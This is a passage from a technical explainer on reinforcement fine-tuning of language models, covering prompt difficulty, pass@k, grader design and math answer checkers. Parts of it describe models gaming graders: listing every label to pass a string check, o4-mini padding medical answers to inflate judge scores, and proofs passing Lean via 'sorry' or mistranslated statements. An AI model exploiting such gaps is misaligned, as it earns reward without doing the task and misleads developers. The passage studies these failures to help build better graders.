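Filtering also shifts training away from hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the model usually fails every attempt at a hard prompt, so the prompt is dropped and mostly prompts of medium difficulty remain. The paper's method instead samples more answers for harder prompts.

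*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that the filter teaches the model to avoid its past errors more than to repeat its rare successes. On a hard prompt, most wrong answers are in groups where every answer failed, so their advantage is zero. Removing those groups makes the average penalty for a wrong answer much larger, while the average reward for a correct answer hardly changes. But the advantages within each remaining group still sum to zero, so comparing the averages overstates the imbalance.

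Newer methods try to avoid generating the useless groups. *ThinkPrior* (2026) reviews several, including one that uses a prompt's reward history to predict whether its next group will be uniform and another that favours prompts with intermediate pass rates. ThinkPrior's own method estimates difficulty from outside observations, so it can choose prompts before the model has attempted any of them.

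Prompts of intermediate difficulty aren't always the best choice. In experiments that trained a Qwen model on only two prompts, *Beyond Variance* found that one easy prompt and one hard prompt worked better than the two whose rewards varied most. The paper's explanation is that a rare success on the hard prompt gives the model a clear example to follow, and a rare failure on the easy one gives it a clear example to avoid. However, experiments with only two prompts are weak evidence for a general rule.

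Prompts that the model nearly always solves can also become useful again. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting the model partway through one of its own failed answers. The model will succeed less often when it has to recover from a mistake than when it starts from the beginning, so its rewards vary again.

### Getting past a pass rate of zero

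When every sampled answer fails, the simplest response is to sample more. But if the true pass rate is 0.1%, a developer needs about 2,300 answers for a 90% chance of at least one success, and few would pay for that many each time a prompt comes up in training. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems, and that most of these problems gave no signal throughout training.

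Another option is to fine-tune the model on worked answers before RFT. Verma advises doing this first and turning to partial credit if the reward then stays at zero. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned version solved clearly more problems at every number of attempts they tried. This evidence is indirect because no RFT followed, but it suggests that worked examples can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the worked answers, which RFT alone doesn't require.

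**Easier versions of the task.** In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a path-finding puzzle. The model is given a list of links describing a hub with ten arms, each ten points long, and must write out the path from the hub to a named endpoint. It never succeeded at first, and its success rate stayed at zero after ordinary reinforcement learning and after each of three methods designed for sparse rewards. Two of those methods give credit for intermediate steps, and the third encourages varied answers. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of some of these methods, but the same code worked on a tiny puzzle that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

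Mixing in an equal number of puzzles with five arms of five points solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Two other easier puzzles did not work. With two arms of five points, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. With five arms of two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Neither habit works on the full puzzle, and in both cases the average training reward stalled at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the data. A developer who mixes difficulties should therefore track the reward on each level separately.

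**Partial credit.** In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created a programming language, adapted from a puzzle game about sorting robots, that no model could have seen before. On one family of problems in this language, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each, and training with pass/fail rewards did not help. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 training steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct.

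Training succeeded with a short period of partial credit followed by pass/fail rewards. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved essentially the whole family. Partial credit alone may have stalled because a program can pass many tests without solving the task, but it did bring the model close enough for complete successes to appear. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports a coding run that also rewarded the share of new requirements met, so that a group without a complete solution could still produce an update.

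**Hints and partial solutions.** A hint shortens the part of the task that the model must solve alone. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will complete all five about 1% of the time, and 8% of groups of eight will be mixed. If the prompt includes the first three steps, the pass rate rises to 16% and about 75% of groups will be mixed. The developer then has to withdraw the hints gradually, since users won't provide them. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* reports that guidance from a teacher model turned many of its inert problems into useful training material.

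These results qualify OpenAI's warning that a model with a 0% success rate cannot bootstrap to a higher one. The warning holds if the prompts and the pass/fail grader stay fixed and the true pass rate is zero. More generally, training requires some answers to score higher than others, and a developer can often make that happen by changing the data or the grader.

Progress may still take a long time to show. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts that stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable. While every reward in a group is zero, the developer can't tell from the rewards which prompts are close to becoming solvable. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such plateaus when a training set mixes short tasks with much longer ones. Until the model can reason reliably through the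 longer tasks, it gets few rewards on them, mostly from lucky guesses, and learns little from those. This is a reason to avoid large jumps in difficulty.

### New ability or better odds

If a model can only learn from answers it already produces, RFT might make its existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

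Whether training appears to help can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and with 64 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@64 has fallen to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one of their own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

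To check whether the original models had been guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. Results on code showed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. They also found that the original models assigned high probability to the answers that the trained models wrote. They concluded that current methods work within the limits of the original model.

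*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this view on a smaller scale. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after training. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. However, its average pass@1 on them was already 23.5%, so they were not far beyond its ability. The paper also found that short training runs mostly improved formatting, while another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under grading that overlooked formatting errors.

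One reply is that most experiments stopped too early. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a study by Liu and colleagues in which longer training extended what a model could do on tasks where it had started out weak, including puzzles with shapes made of letters. Sun and colleagues' own experiment is stronger evidence, because their model solved none of the test puzzles at first. If they sampled 128 answers for each of the 100 puzzles, all 12,800 answers failed, which puts the average initial pass rate below roughly 0.02%. Making existing successes more frequent could hardly explain a rise from there to nearly 100%. In Sun and colleagues' transfer tests, models handled harder variants and combinations of familiar skills fairly well but did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

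Work from 2026 suggests that the answer depends on the task and on how long training lasts. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared 15 training recipes on three kinds of logical reasoning. On deductive tasks, every recipe beat the original model at every number of attempts up to 128. On inductive tasks, the original model had nearly caught up by 128 attempts. On analogies, the original model's success rate rose from about 10% with one attempt to 65% with 128. Nearly all the trained models had almost stopped producing different answers, and they stayed at about 85% however many attempts they had.

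*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model through training and found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. It attributes this to training first bringing out dormant reasoning patterns and then making them reliable. Some of the early rise could also come from better formatting. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models after a teacher model helped with problems near the edge of their ability. Much of these gains may have come from the teacher, so they aren't good evidence of what reinforcement learning can discover by itself.

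Pass@k is a good measure of whether a model can reach a correct answer within a stated number of attempts, but it can't establish that an ability is absent. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 23% chance of solving it in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024, so the apparent limit of its ability depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. A high pass@k also provides no evidence about reasoning when blind guesses often succeed, as on a task with three labels.

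The choice of k depends on how people will use the model. If users see one answer and can't check it, pass@1 matters most, and raising it from 1% to 90% is valuable whether or not the ability is new. If a program can check answers without a reference answer, as tests can for code, the developer could sample the untrained model up to 64 times and keep an answer that passes. That might recover much of the gain without training, but each query would cost up to 64 times as much.

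## The grader: turning an answer into a reward

A grader is a function that takes a prompt, the model's answer and any data stored with the prompt, and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward over the training prompts and the answers the model samples for them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes this goal as maximising E[R(y, y*)], where y is the sampled answer, y* is the reference answer, R is the grader and E is the average.

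The grader is the only part of the training objective that represents what the developer wants, apart from any penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the grader for a medical summary ignores dosages, training does not reward the model for getting them right.

A grader applies an explicit criterion, written as code or instructions. The reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback instead learns its criterion from people's preferences, so developers can only infer it from the model's scores. The difference is smaller when the grader is itself a language model, because how it interprets the instructions also comes from training.

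OpenAI uses the same graders for RFT and for evaluations, but a fault in a grader does more harm in training. Suppose a grader accepts any answer that ends with "all of the above", even when it is wrong, and 2% of the model's answers end that way. An evaluation, which only measures the model, will overstate its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. In training, the grader rewards those answers, so the model writes more of them and the error grows.

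### The kinds of grader in OpenAI's interface

OpenAI's *Graders* documents four basic kinds of grader and a fifth that combines them. OpenAI is retiring its graders along with its evaluation and fine-tuning services, but Microsoft uses the same design. The developer supplies a single grader, which may combine several others.

| Kind | How it scores an answer | What it returns | If grading fails |
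|---|---|---|---|
| String check | Tests whether the answer equals or contains a given text | 0 or 1 | Not stated |
| Text similarity | Measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer | 0 to 1 | Not stated |
| Python | Runs a function that the developer wrote | The function's result | 0 |
| Model score | Asks a language model for a score | A number within a set range | 0 if the output isn't a number |
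| Multigrader | Applies a formula to the other graders' scores | The formula's result | Not stated |

A string check suits a yes-or-no answer or the name of a city. A string check that accepts any answer containing the reference is easy to exploit. If the labels are "yes", "no" and "needs review", an answer that lists all three will always pass.

Text similarity gives credit for near misses, which helps with misspelt names. But similar wording can have a very different meaning. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" share most of their letters but are opposite conditions.

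A Python grader can apply any rule a program can compute within OpenAI's limits, which include two minutes of running time and no network access. A model grader can recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. OpenAI asks the grading model for its reasoning steps as well as a number, and cuts off any score outside the chosen range.

The zeros in the last column can distort training because the algorithm treats them the same as zeros for wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 0.75 and a Python grader tries to convert each answer to a decimal. Three answers say "0.75" and get 1, while the fourth says "3/4", crashes the grader and gets 0. Under GRPO, that correct answer gets an advantage of −1.73. A zero can also be too high. OpenAI suggests that a grading prompt could include a score of −1 for answers that break some condition. If the range runs from −1 to 1, an answer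 that makes the judge return something other than a number gets 0, which is better than the −1 for a bad answer.

OpenAI reports grading errors separately from rewards, so a developer can tell a grader crash from a wrong answer. It considers a small share of unreadable answers normal, especially early in training, but a large share suggests that the grader is set to read the wrong fields or the answer format is misconfigured. If a Python grader crashes often enough, the whole job fails.

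### Combining scores: the security review

OpenAI's security-policy demonstration uses a multigrader. A string check scores the label 0 or 1, and a model judge scores the written explanation from 0 to 1. The formula is

reward = 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation

A right label with an explanation scored 0.75 earns 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875, and a wrong label with the same explanation earns 0.375. A wrong label with an explanation scored 1 earns 0.5, the same as a right label with an explanation scored 0.

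Nothing in the grader prevents an answer from pairing a wrong label with a good explanation. The judge's prompt contains the policy, the reference explanation and the model's explanation, but not the model's label, so the judge can't detect a contradiction between the label and the explanation. For example, an answer could carry the label "yes" and then explain correctly that the policy doesn't settle the question.

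Under GRPO, the partial reward can even make a wrong label more likely. Suppose all four answers in a group have the wrong label, and their explanations score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The rewards are 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.088. The first answer's reward is only 0.125 above the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about +1.41. A lone correct answer in a pass/fail group of four would get about +1.73. The update applies to the whole answer, so it reinforces the wrong label along with the better explanation.

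OpenAI's formulas also allow multiplication, which can make the label a condition for earning anything:

| Answer | OpenAI's formula | label × explanation | label × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, explanation 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Right label, explanation 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong label, explanation 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label, explanation 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

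The last formula keeps OpenAI's rewards for right labels and gives none for wrong ones, but the model learns nothing from a group with no right labels. With only three labels, such groups should be uncommon unless the model strongly favours a wrong one. A sum makes more sense when each part is useful by itself. OpenAI's other example averages the scores for a name and an email address that a model has extracted from a text, where a correct email address still has some value even if the name is misspelt.

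With any formula, the average reward can rise without the labels improving. OpenAI publishes a separate reward curve for each part of a multigrader, where a developer could see this happening.

### Partial credit for a ranked list

OpenAI used a graded score when it introduced RFT in December 2024. The task was to identify the gene responsible for a patient's rare disease. Justin Reese, a computational biologist at Berkeley Lab, and his collaborators had assembled about 1,100 training examples from published case reports. Each listed the patient's symptoms and symptoms the patient didn't have, which help rule genes out. The model had to return a list of candidate genes, most likely first, with an explanation.

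The grader gave a reward of 1 if the correct gene came first and about 0.7 if it came second, with the score falling towards 0 further down the list. Suppose the correct gene is second in one answer, fourth in another and missing from the other two. A grader that rewarded only first place would give all four answers 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. With partial credit, the rewards might be 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, which give the best answer an advantage of about +1.57.

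Before RFT, o1-mini put the correct gene first in 17.7% of about 200 test cases. After RFT it did so in 31%, compared with 25% for the larger o1. (These numbers come from a machine transcript of the livestream that drops some decimal points, printing 17.7% as "177%" and the 0.7 as "7".) None of the correct genes in the validation data were correct answers in the training data, so the model couldn't have succeeded by memorising which symptoms went with which gene.

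The 13-point gain is about three standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point lead over o1 is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. OpenAI didn't report a run in which only first place earned a reward, so we can't tell from the demonstration whether partial credit helped. Since o1-mini was already right in more than a sixth of cases, pass/fail rewards would probably also have produced plenty of groups with both right and wrong answers.

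Partial credit fits the purpose here. Reese said that a ranked list is useful even when the correct gene isn't first, because a researcher can look at all the possibilities. But if the score depends only on the correct gene's position, adding genes to the bottom of the list can never lower it. A developer who wanted short lists would have to limit their length or subtract from the score for each extra gene.

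### Pass/fail or graded scores

OpenAI tells developers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", saying that a score that rises gradually as answers improve gives a better training signal. For extracting facts from documents, it recommends continuous measures such as F1 scores. Verma argues even more strongly for graded scores and blames pass/fail rewards for the most common failure in the handbook's training runs.

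Tülu 3, however, used only rewards of 0 and 1, as much research does. In the Interconnects post, Lambert warned that reward shaping (designing intermediate rewards to guide learning) is "known to be a rabbit hole". Experiments published in 2026 partly support his warning.

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs, which it could revise up to three times after seeing the test results. When a program earned a reward only by passing every test, 60–70% of groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Rewarding the share of tests passed made such groups much rarer. But the model trained this way solved 29.4% of the competition problems in CodeElo, compared with 31.6% for the model trained on pass/fail rewards. On four other measures, it did slightly better on two and slightly worse on two.

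Wang and colleagues blame the large number of easy tests. In 53% of their training problems, more than nine-tenths of the tests were easy, meaning that the untrained model's programs already passed each of them over 80% of the time. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. A program that passes only the easy tests gets a reward of 0.9, while one that passes the hard test but fails two easy ones because of a small mistake gets 0.8, so training favours the program that fails the hard test.

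Their remedy gives more weight to tests that the model rarely passes and less to each test in a large group of similar difficulty. It also adds a separate reward for passing every test. This raised the CodeElo score to 40.4%, almost 9 points above pass/fail training. Only part of that gain came from partial credit, because a version with their other changes but no partial credit scored 34.7%. The benefit was much smaller when the model had only one attempt at each problem, averaging 1.3 points across six measures.

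*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains another way that partial credit can fail. How strongly training reinforces an answer depends on the answer's probability as well as its advantage. Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time, a half-correct one 30% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.16, so the advantage is 0.84 for the correct answer and 0.34 for the half-correct one. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.0084 for the correct answer and 0.102 for the half-correct one, about 12 times as much. The model soon gives the half-correct answer almost every time, which leaves little variation to learn from.

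With pass/fail rewards, the average is 0.01, and only the correct answer scores above it. Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one prompt and exact updates, the delay from rewarding mediocre answers can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Real training depends on samples. At a pass rate of 1%, most groups of eight would contain no correct answer, so pass/fail rewards would not steer the model toward mediocre answers but would usually give it nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues' analysis also suggests that rewarding half-correct answers does less harm when they resemble fully correct ones, since learning one then helps with the other.

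They tested the idea by asking a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to meet two conditions in each reply, such as starting with a verb. A partial-credit grader gave 0.5 for each condition met, and a pass/fail grader gave 1 only if both were met. When one condition was much easier for the untrained model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while pass/fail rewards taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both graders tended to work. The exceptions included cases where one condition was much easier but partial credit worked and pass/fail rewards failed.

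These results fit Sun and colleagues' experiment on the invented programming language, where partial credit got the model started but it needed pass/fail rewards to finish. *RSPO* (2026) describes a similar problem on WebShop, a simulated online shop. When a small Qwen model trained only on a dense reward (one that gives feedback more often than a reward for final success), the reward kept rising, but the success rate rose and then fell. The paper's method always uses the outcome reward for the final model.

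Partial credit also gives a model more ways to score well without being right. OpenAI's May 2025 guide, *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, describes training o4-mini on 100 medical questions with three graded scores in turn. The first combined text similarity with an exact match, and the reward didn't improve. The second used a judge that added up points for synonyms, related diseases and shared words. Scores sometimes rose by 20–30 points, but only because the model had begun to pad its answers. For example, where the reference answer was "aspirin", the model also gave a dose and a second drug.

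The third grader put 90% of the weight on clinical meaning and included examples of how to score near misses. OpenAI reports a gain of about 5 points on 100 test questions. The same judge scored the test and provided the training rewards, so this isn't independent evidence that the answers were medically better. Even this stricter grader gives "beta-thalassemia minor" a score of 0.488 when the reference answer is "beta-thalassemia major", a much more serious condition.

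Some denser rewards also require a lot of computation. Counting passed tests takes almost none, and Wang and colleagues' more elaborate version added less than 0.02% to training time. But *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a reward that had to be estimated by extra sampling. The model trained with this reward scored 1.5 points higher than one trained on final outcomes alone after the same number of updates, but lower when the two were compared at equal generated tokens or equal computing time.

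Pass/fail rewards are a sensible starting point when full success is clearly defined and the model already produces enough mixed groups, in which some answers pass and others fail. Partial credit is most useful when full successes are too rare to learn from, and a developer can reduce or remove it once they become common. In either case, the share of fully correct answers is worth tracking separately from the average reward.

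### The gap between a check and a goal

A check tests one property of an answer, and the developer hopes that answers with this property also meet the goal. They may not, even when the check is extremely reliable, as in formal proof. In Lean, the proof checker used in JURY-RL, someone writes a mathematical statement in a precise language, and Lean confirms that every step in a proof of that statement follows from its rules. But Lean cannot determine whether the statement expresses the problem the developer had in mind.

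Suppose a developer wants a proof that every real number x with x² = 2 also has x⁴ = 4, but the formal statement says "integer" instead of "real number". The statement is still true, but only because no integer has a square of 2. A model could prove it by showing this, without working out x⁴. The same argument would prove that x⁴ = 5. Lean would correctly accept both proofs, but neither would show any understanding of the original problem.

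Less obvious differences can have the same effect. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A model can therefore prove that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

The damage from a mistranslation depends on who writes the statements. If people write them before training, a mistranslation is much like a wrong reference answer, and a second person can catch it by comparing the statement with the original problem. If the model writes its own statements and earns a reward for any accepted proof, training will favour the translations that are easiest to prove, including faulty ones. The developer could add a judge to compare each translation with the original, but the reward would then depend on the judge as well as on Lean.

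The program that runs the proof checker can also cause wrong rewards. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives a warning instead of an error. A grader that looked only for errors would reward a model that wrote "sorry" instead of a proof.

Most graders leave wider gaps than this. Shang and colleagues point out that rewards for mathematics usually don't check the intermediate steps, and that no set of tests covers everything a program might do. *Soft-SVeRL* describes rewards from exact checks as reliable and not directly manipulable by the model. It's true that a model can't change the rules of arithmetic, but it can still find answers that pass the check without doing what the task intended. Verma more carefully calls rule-based rewards hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". For the digits puzzle, a program that only checked that the answer came to 100 would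 give full marks to the answer "100", so it also has to check that the answer uses the digits 1 to 9, once each and in order.

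## Checking answers by parsing

A rule-based checker finds the final answer in a response, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Lambert said on his slides that OpenAI used a specialised language model to extract answers, but that early replications could start with Python code. Researchers wrote most rule-based checkers for mathematics, where models often answer in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The LaTeX command `\boxed{42}` prints 42 in a box, and many training prompts include an instruction to give the final answer in this form.

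### From a response to a reward

The main steps fit in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
grade(response, reference):
    answer = contents of the last \boxed{...} in response
    if there is no box: return 0
    a = normalise(answer)
    b = normalise(reference)
    if a and b are the same text: return 1
    if a and b are both numbers:
        return 1 if |a - b| <= tolerance, otherwise 0
    if simplify(a - b) is 0: return 1
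    return 0
```

Normalisation removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces or the choice between `\frac` and `\dfrac`, which print the same fraction at different sizes. The checker then compares the answers in several ways, starting with those that need the least computation. The last comparison uses a computer algebra library, usually SymPy, to subtract one expression from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero, so the checker can accept x² + 2x + 1 when the reference answer is (x + 1)².

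Simplification can be slow, so checkers set a time limit. Verifiers' *MathRubric*, a documentation page for an open training library, gives a default of five seconds, after which the reward is 0. A correct but complicated answer can therefore receive no reward if it takes too long to simplify.

### One value in many forms

Lambert's slide lists .05, 1/20, `\frac{1}{2}`, 5E-02 and 5 x 10^-2 to show why extraction can be complicated. Four of them equal 0.05. But `\frac{1}{2}` is one half, presumably a slip for `\frac{1}{20}`, and a sound checker must reject it. With 0.05 as the reference answer, the steps work out like this:

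| Answer | After normalisation | What settles it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 0.05 | Same text | 1 |
| 1/20 | 1/20 | Same number | 1 |
| `\frac{1}{20}` | 1/20 | Same number | 1 |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | 1/2 | Different number (0.5) | 0 |
| 5E-02 | 5E-02 | Same number | 1 |
| 5 x 10^-2 | 5 × 10^(−2) | Same number | 1 |
| 5% | 5/100 | Same number | 1 |

None of these forms needs algebra. The rule for 5 x 10^-2 has to treat x as a multiplication sign. That would be wrong for an answer such as 5x, so the rule should apply only when x comes before a power of ten.

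The last row depends on the developer's choice. Math-Verify, a widely used open library, converts 5% to 0.05. The *grader.py* file in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models on images, deletes the percent sign and leaves 5, which matches 0.05 only if a later step allows for a factor of 100. By default, the checker that Alibaba published with Qwen2.5-Math accepts the reference number, a hundredth of it or a hundred times it, so a plain 5 also passes when the right answer is 0.05.

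Units raise a similar problem. Deleting them lets "5 cm" match a reference answer of 5. But if the reference answer is "5 cm", deleting units also accepts "5 m", which is wrong, and rejects "50 mm", which is correct. Fireworks AI's *Math Evaluation*, documentation for a commercial training service, describes a setting that keeps units in the comparison. It's usually simpler to ask for a length in centimetres and have the model write only the number.

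For sets and intervals, the checker has to parse each answer as the right kind of object. The sets {1, 2} and {2, 1} are equal, so order shouldn't matter. But (1, 2) could be either a point, which differs from (2, 1), or the interval between 1 and 2. An interval may also be written as an inequality, such as x > 3 for (3, ∞), and the checker will match the two only if it has a rule for converting one into the other.

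Checking rounded answers requires a tolerance. If the reference answer is 600/7, or about 85.714, a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 accepts 85.71 but rejects 85.7. The prompt should specify the number of decimal places, because otherwise either answer could be sensible.

A response may also contain several answers. If the model boxes 5, then corrects itself and boxes 7, the checker can take the last box as the final answer. If the model writes "5 or 7" in one box and only 7 is right, the checker should reject it, so looking for a match anywhere in the box isn't enough. When an equation has two solutions, the checker should require both and allow no extras.

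### What open checkers do

Math-Verify follows the pseudocode fairly closely. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the library repairs LaTeX commands, units and malformed fractions, then converts the answer to a SymPy expression. It has separate rules for percentages, matrices, complex numbers, sets and intervals.

*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face used its Math-Verify library to repair a public ranking of open models. The old checker looked for one exact sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." DeepSeek's models usually boxed their answers instead, and their scores almost tripled under the new checker. Across 3,751 models, the average gain was 61 problems out of 1,324, or 4.66 points. Hugging Face was promoting its own tool, and the post doesn't report how many wrong answers the new checker accepts.

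The training library verl includes several checkers, which other projects have copied. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* adapts one of them and has a function that returns the last boxed expression. Qwen2.5-Math's checker began as a script for evaluating finished models. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* simplifies it for a reinforcement fine-tuning library, keeping only the parsing rules for boxed answers.

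Small choices in parsing code can change the reward. XTuner, another open training library, searches only the last 300 characters of a response to a GSM8K word problem. Its strict mode requires a number after four hash signs, while its flexible mode takes the last number it finds. A parser in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library reads the answer from between a pair of tags and uses Math-Verify only if the developer has installed it, so the same training script may grade the same answer differently on two machines.

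### How much depends on extraction

The clearest test, in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), used three extraction rules to score the same set of answers from a Qwen3 model to 1,319 GSM8K problems. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and requiring a number after four hash signs gave 87.87%. A loose rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, perhaps because it often picked up intermediate results. The choice of extraction rule changed the measured accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

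*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that while Ai2 was building the tests for its Tülu 3 models, it found that models often ignored the requested answer format on MATH, a set of competition problems, even after seeing four examples of it. Ai2 replaced its single extraction pattern with a "flex" scheme that tries three: the requested sentence, the last bracketed answer, and the text between the last two dollar signs, which enclose formulas in LaTeX. This sometimes raised evaluation scores by up to 10 points. In training, the same extraction failure would give the correct answers it missed a reward of 0.

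Gaps can be larger when the prompt asks for a different answer format from the one the model usually produces. The recipe published with DAPO asks for a line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 models tend to put their answers in a box even when not asked to. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports MATH-500 scores 20 to more than 40 points below Alibaba's published figures when the checker looked only for that line. A follow-up by the same group, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), estimates that once the checker can also read boxes, testing for mathematical equivalence instead of comparing text adds about 18 more points to one Qwen3 model's score.

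### How often checkers reject correct answers

Even when extraction works, a checker can fail to recognise a correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Each checker then compared the rewritten answer with the original. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must be a false negative, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts, including some on deliberately wrong answers.

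Of the four configurations, a string normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work accepted the most equivalent rewrites, at 95.2%. A cascade that tries text, then numbers, then algebra accepted 87.3%. The Math-Verify library accepted 79.9% in its default LaTeX setting and 53.8% in a setting that reads only plain expressions. These two settings disagreed on 49.9% of all the pairs.

These rates don't show that comparing text works best. Xin counted each checker's failures only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, so the paper's description of the inputs as identical isn't quite right. Outside those limits, the string normaliser rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. The separate results are more useful to a developer than the totals:

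| Rewrite of the reference answer | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | String normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces or punctuation | 63% accepted | 50% | 96% |
| Scientific notation | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Percent sign | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unit added | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Unreduced fraction | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Set written another way | 63% | 3% | 0% |

(The row for percent signs is based on only 20 pairs.) The string normaliser would therefore probably reject 5 x 10^-2 from Lambert's list, while Math-Verify's default setting should accept it.

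Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the counted failures in Math-Verify's default setting. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The library's documentation lists spaces and dots among what it cleans up, so the fault may be in how the answer reaches that step. A developer can strip trailing punctuation with a line of code. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer it could parse, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, each of which would normally earn 0 in training.

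Real models don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so Xin's percentages aren't error rates for training. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, then graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a checker used in verl and elsewhere. It rejected about 226,000 boxed answers. Two language models then reviewed the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

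This 38.5% is the share of *rejected* answers that were correct. Researchers sometimes quote it as a false negative rate, which is the share of *correct* answers that the checker rejected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does so in a diagram. The false negative rate must have been much lower. The model wrote about a million answers, and if nearly all of the other 774,000 were correct and accepted, the checker rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones. The true figure is probably a little higher, since some answers had no box. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

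Ordinary language was the most common cause of these rejections. For example, one reference answer was "any odd number of participants", and the model had answered "odd". Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an inequality in place of an interval. Some of the published examples are debatable. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as correct when the reference is 1.27%, but a strict examiner might not. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3, which is a mistake unless the question asked for lowest terms.

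### Wrong answers that pass

Rule-based checkers accept wrong answers much less often than they reject correct ones. On MATH-500, the checker with 10.4% false negatives had no false positives. When these checkers do accept wrong answers, it is mostly because of rules added to make them more lenient.

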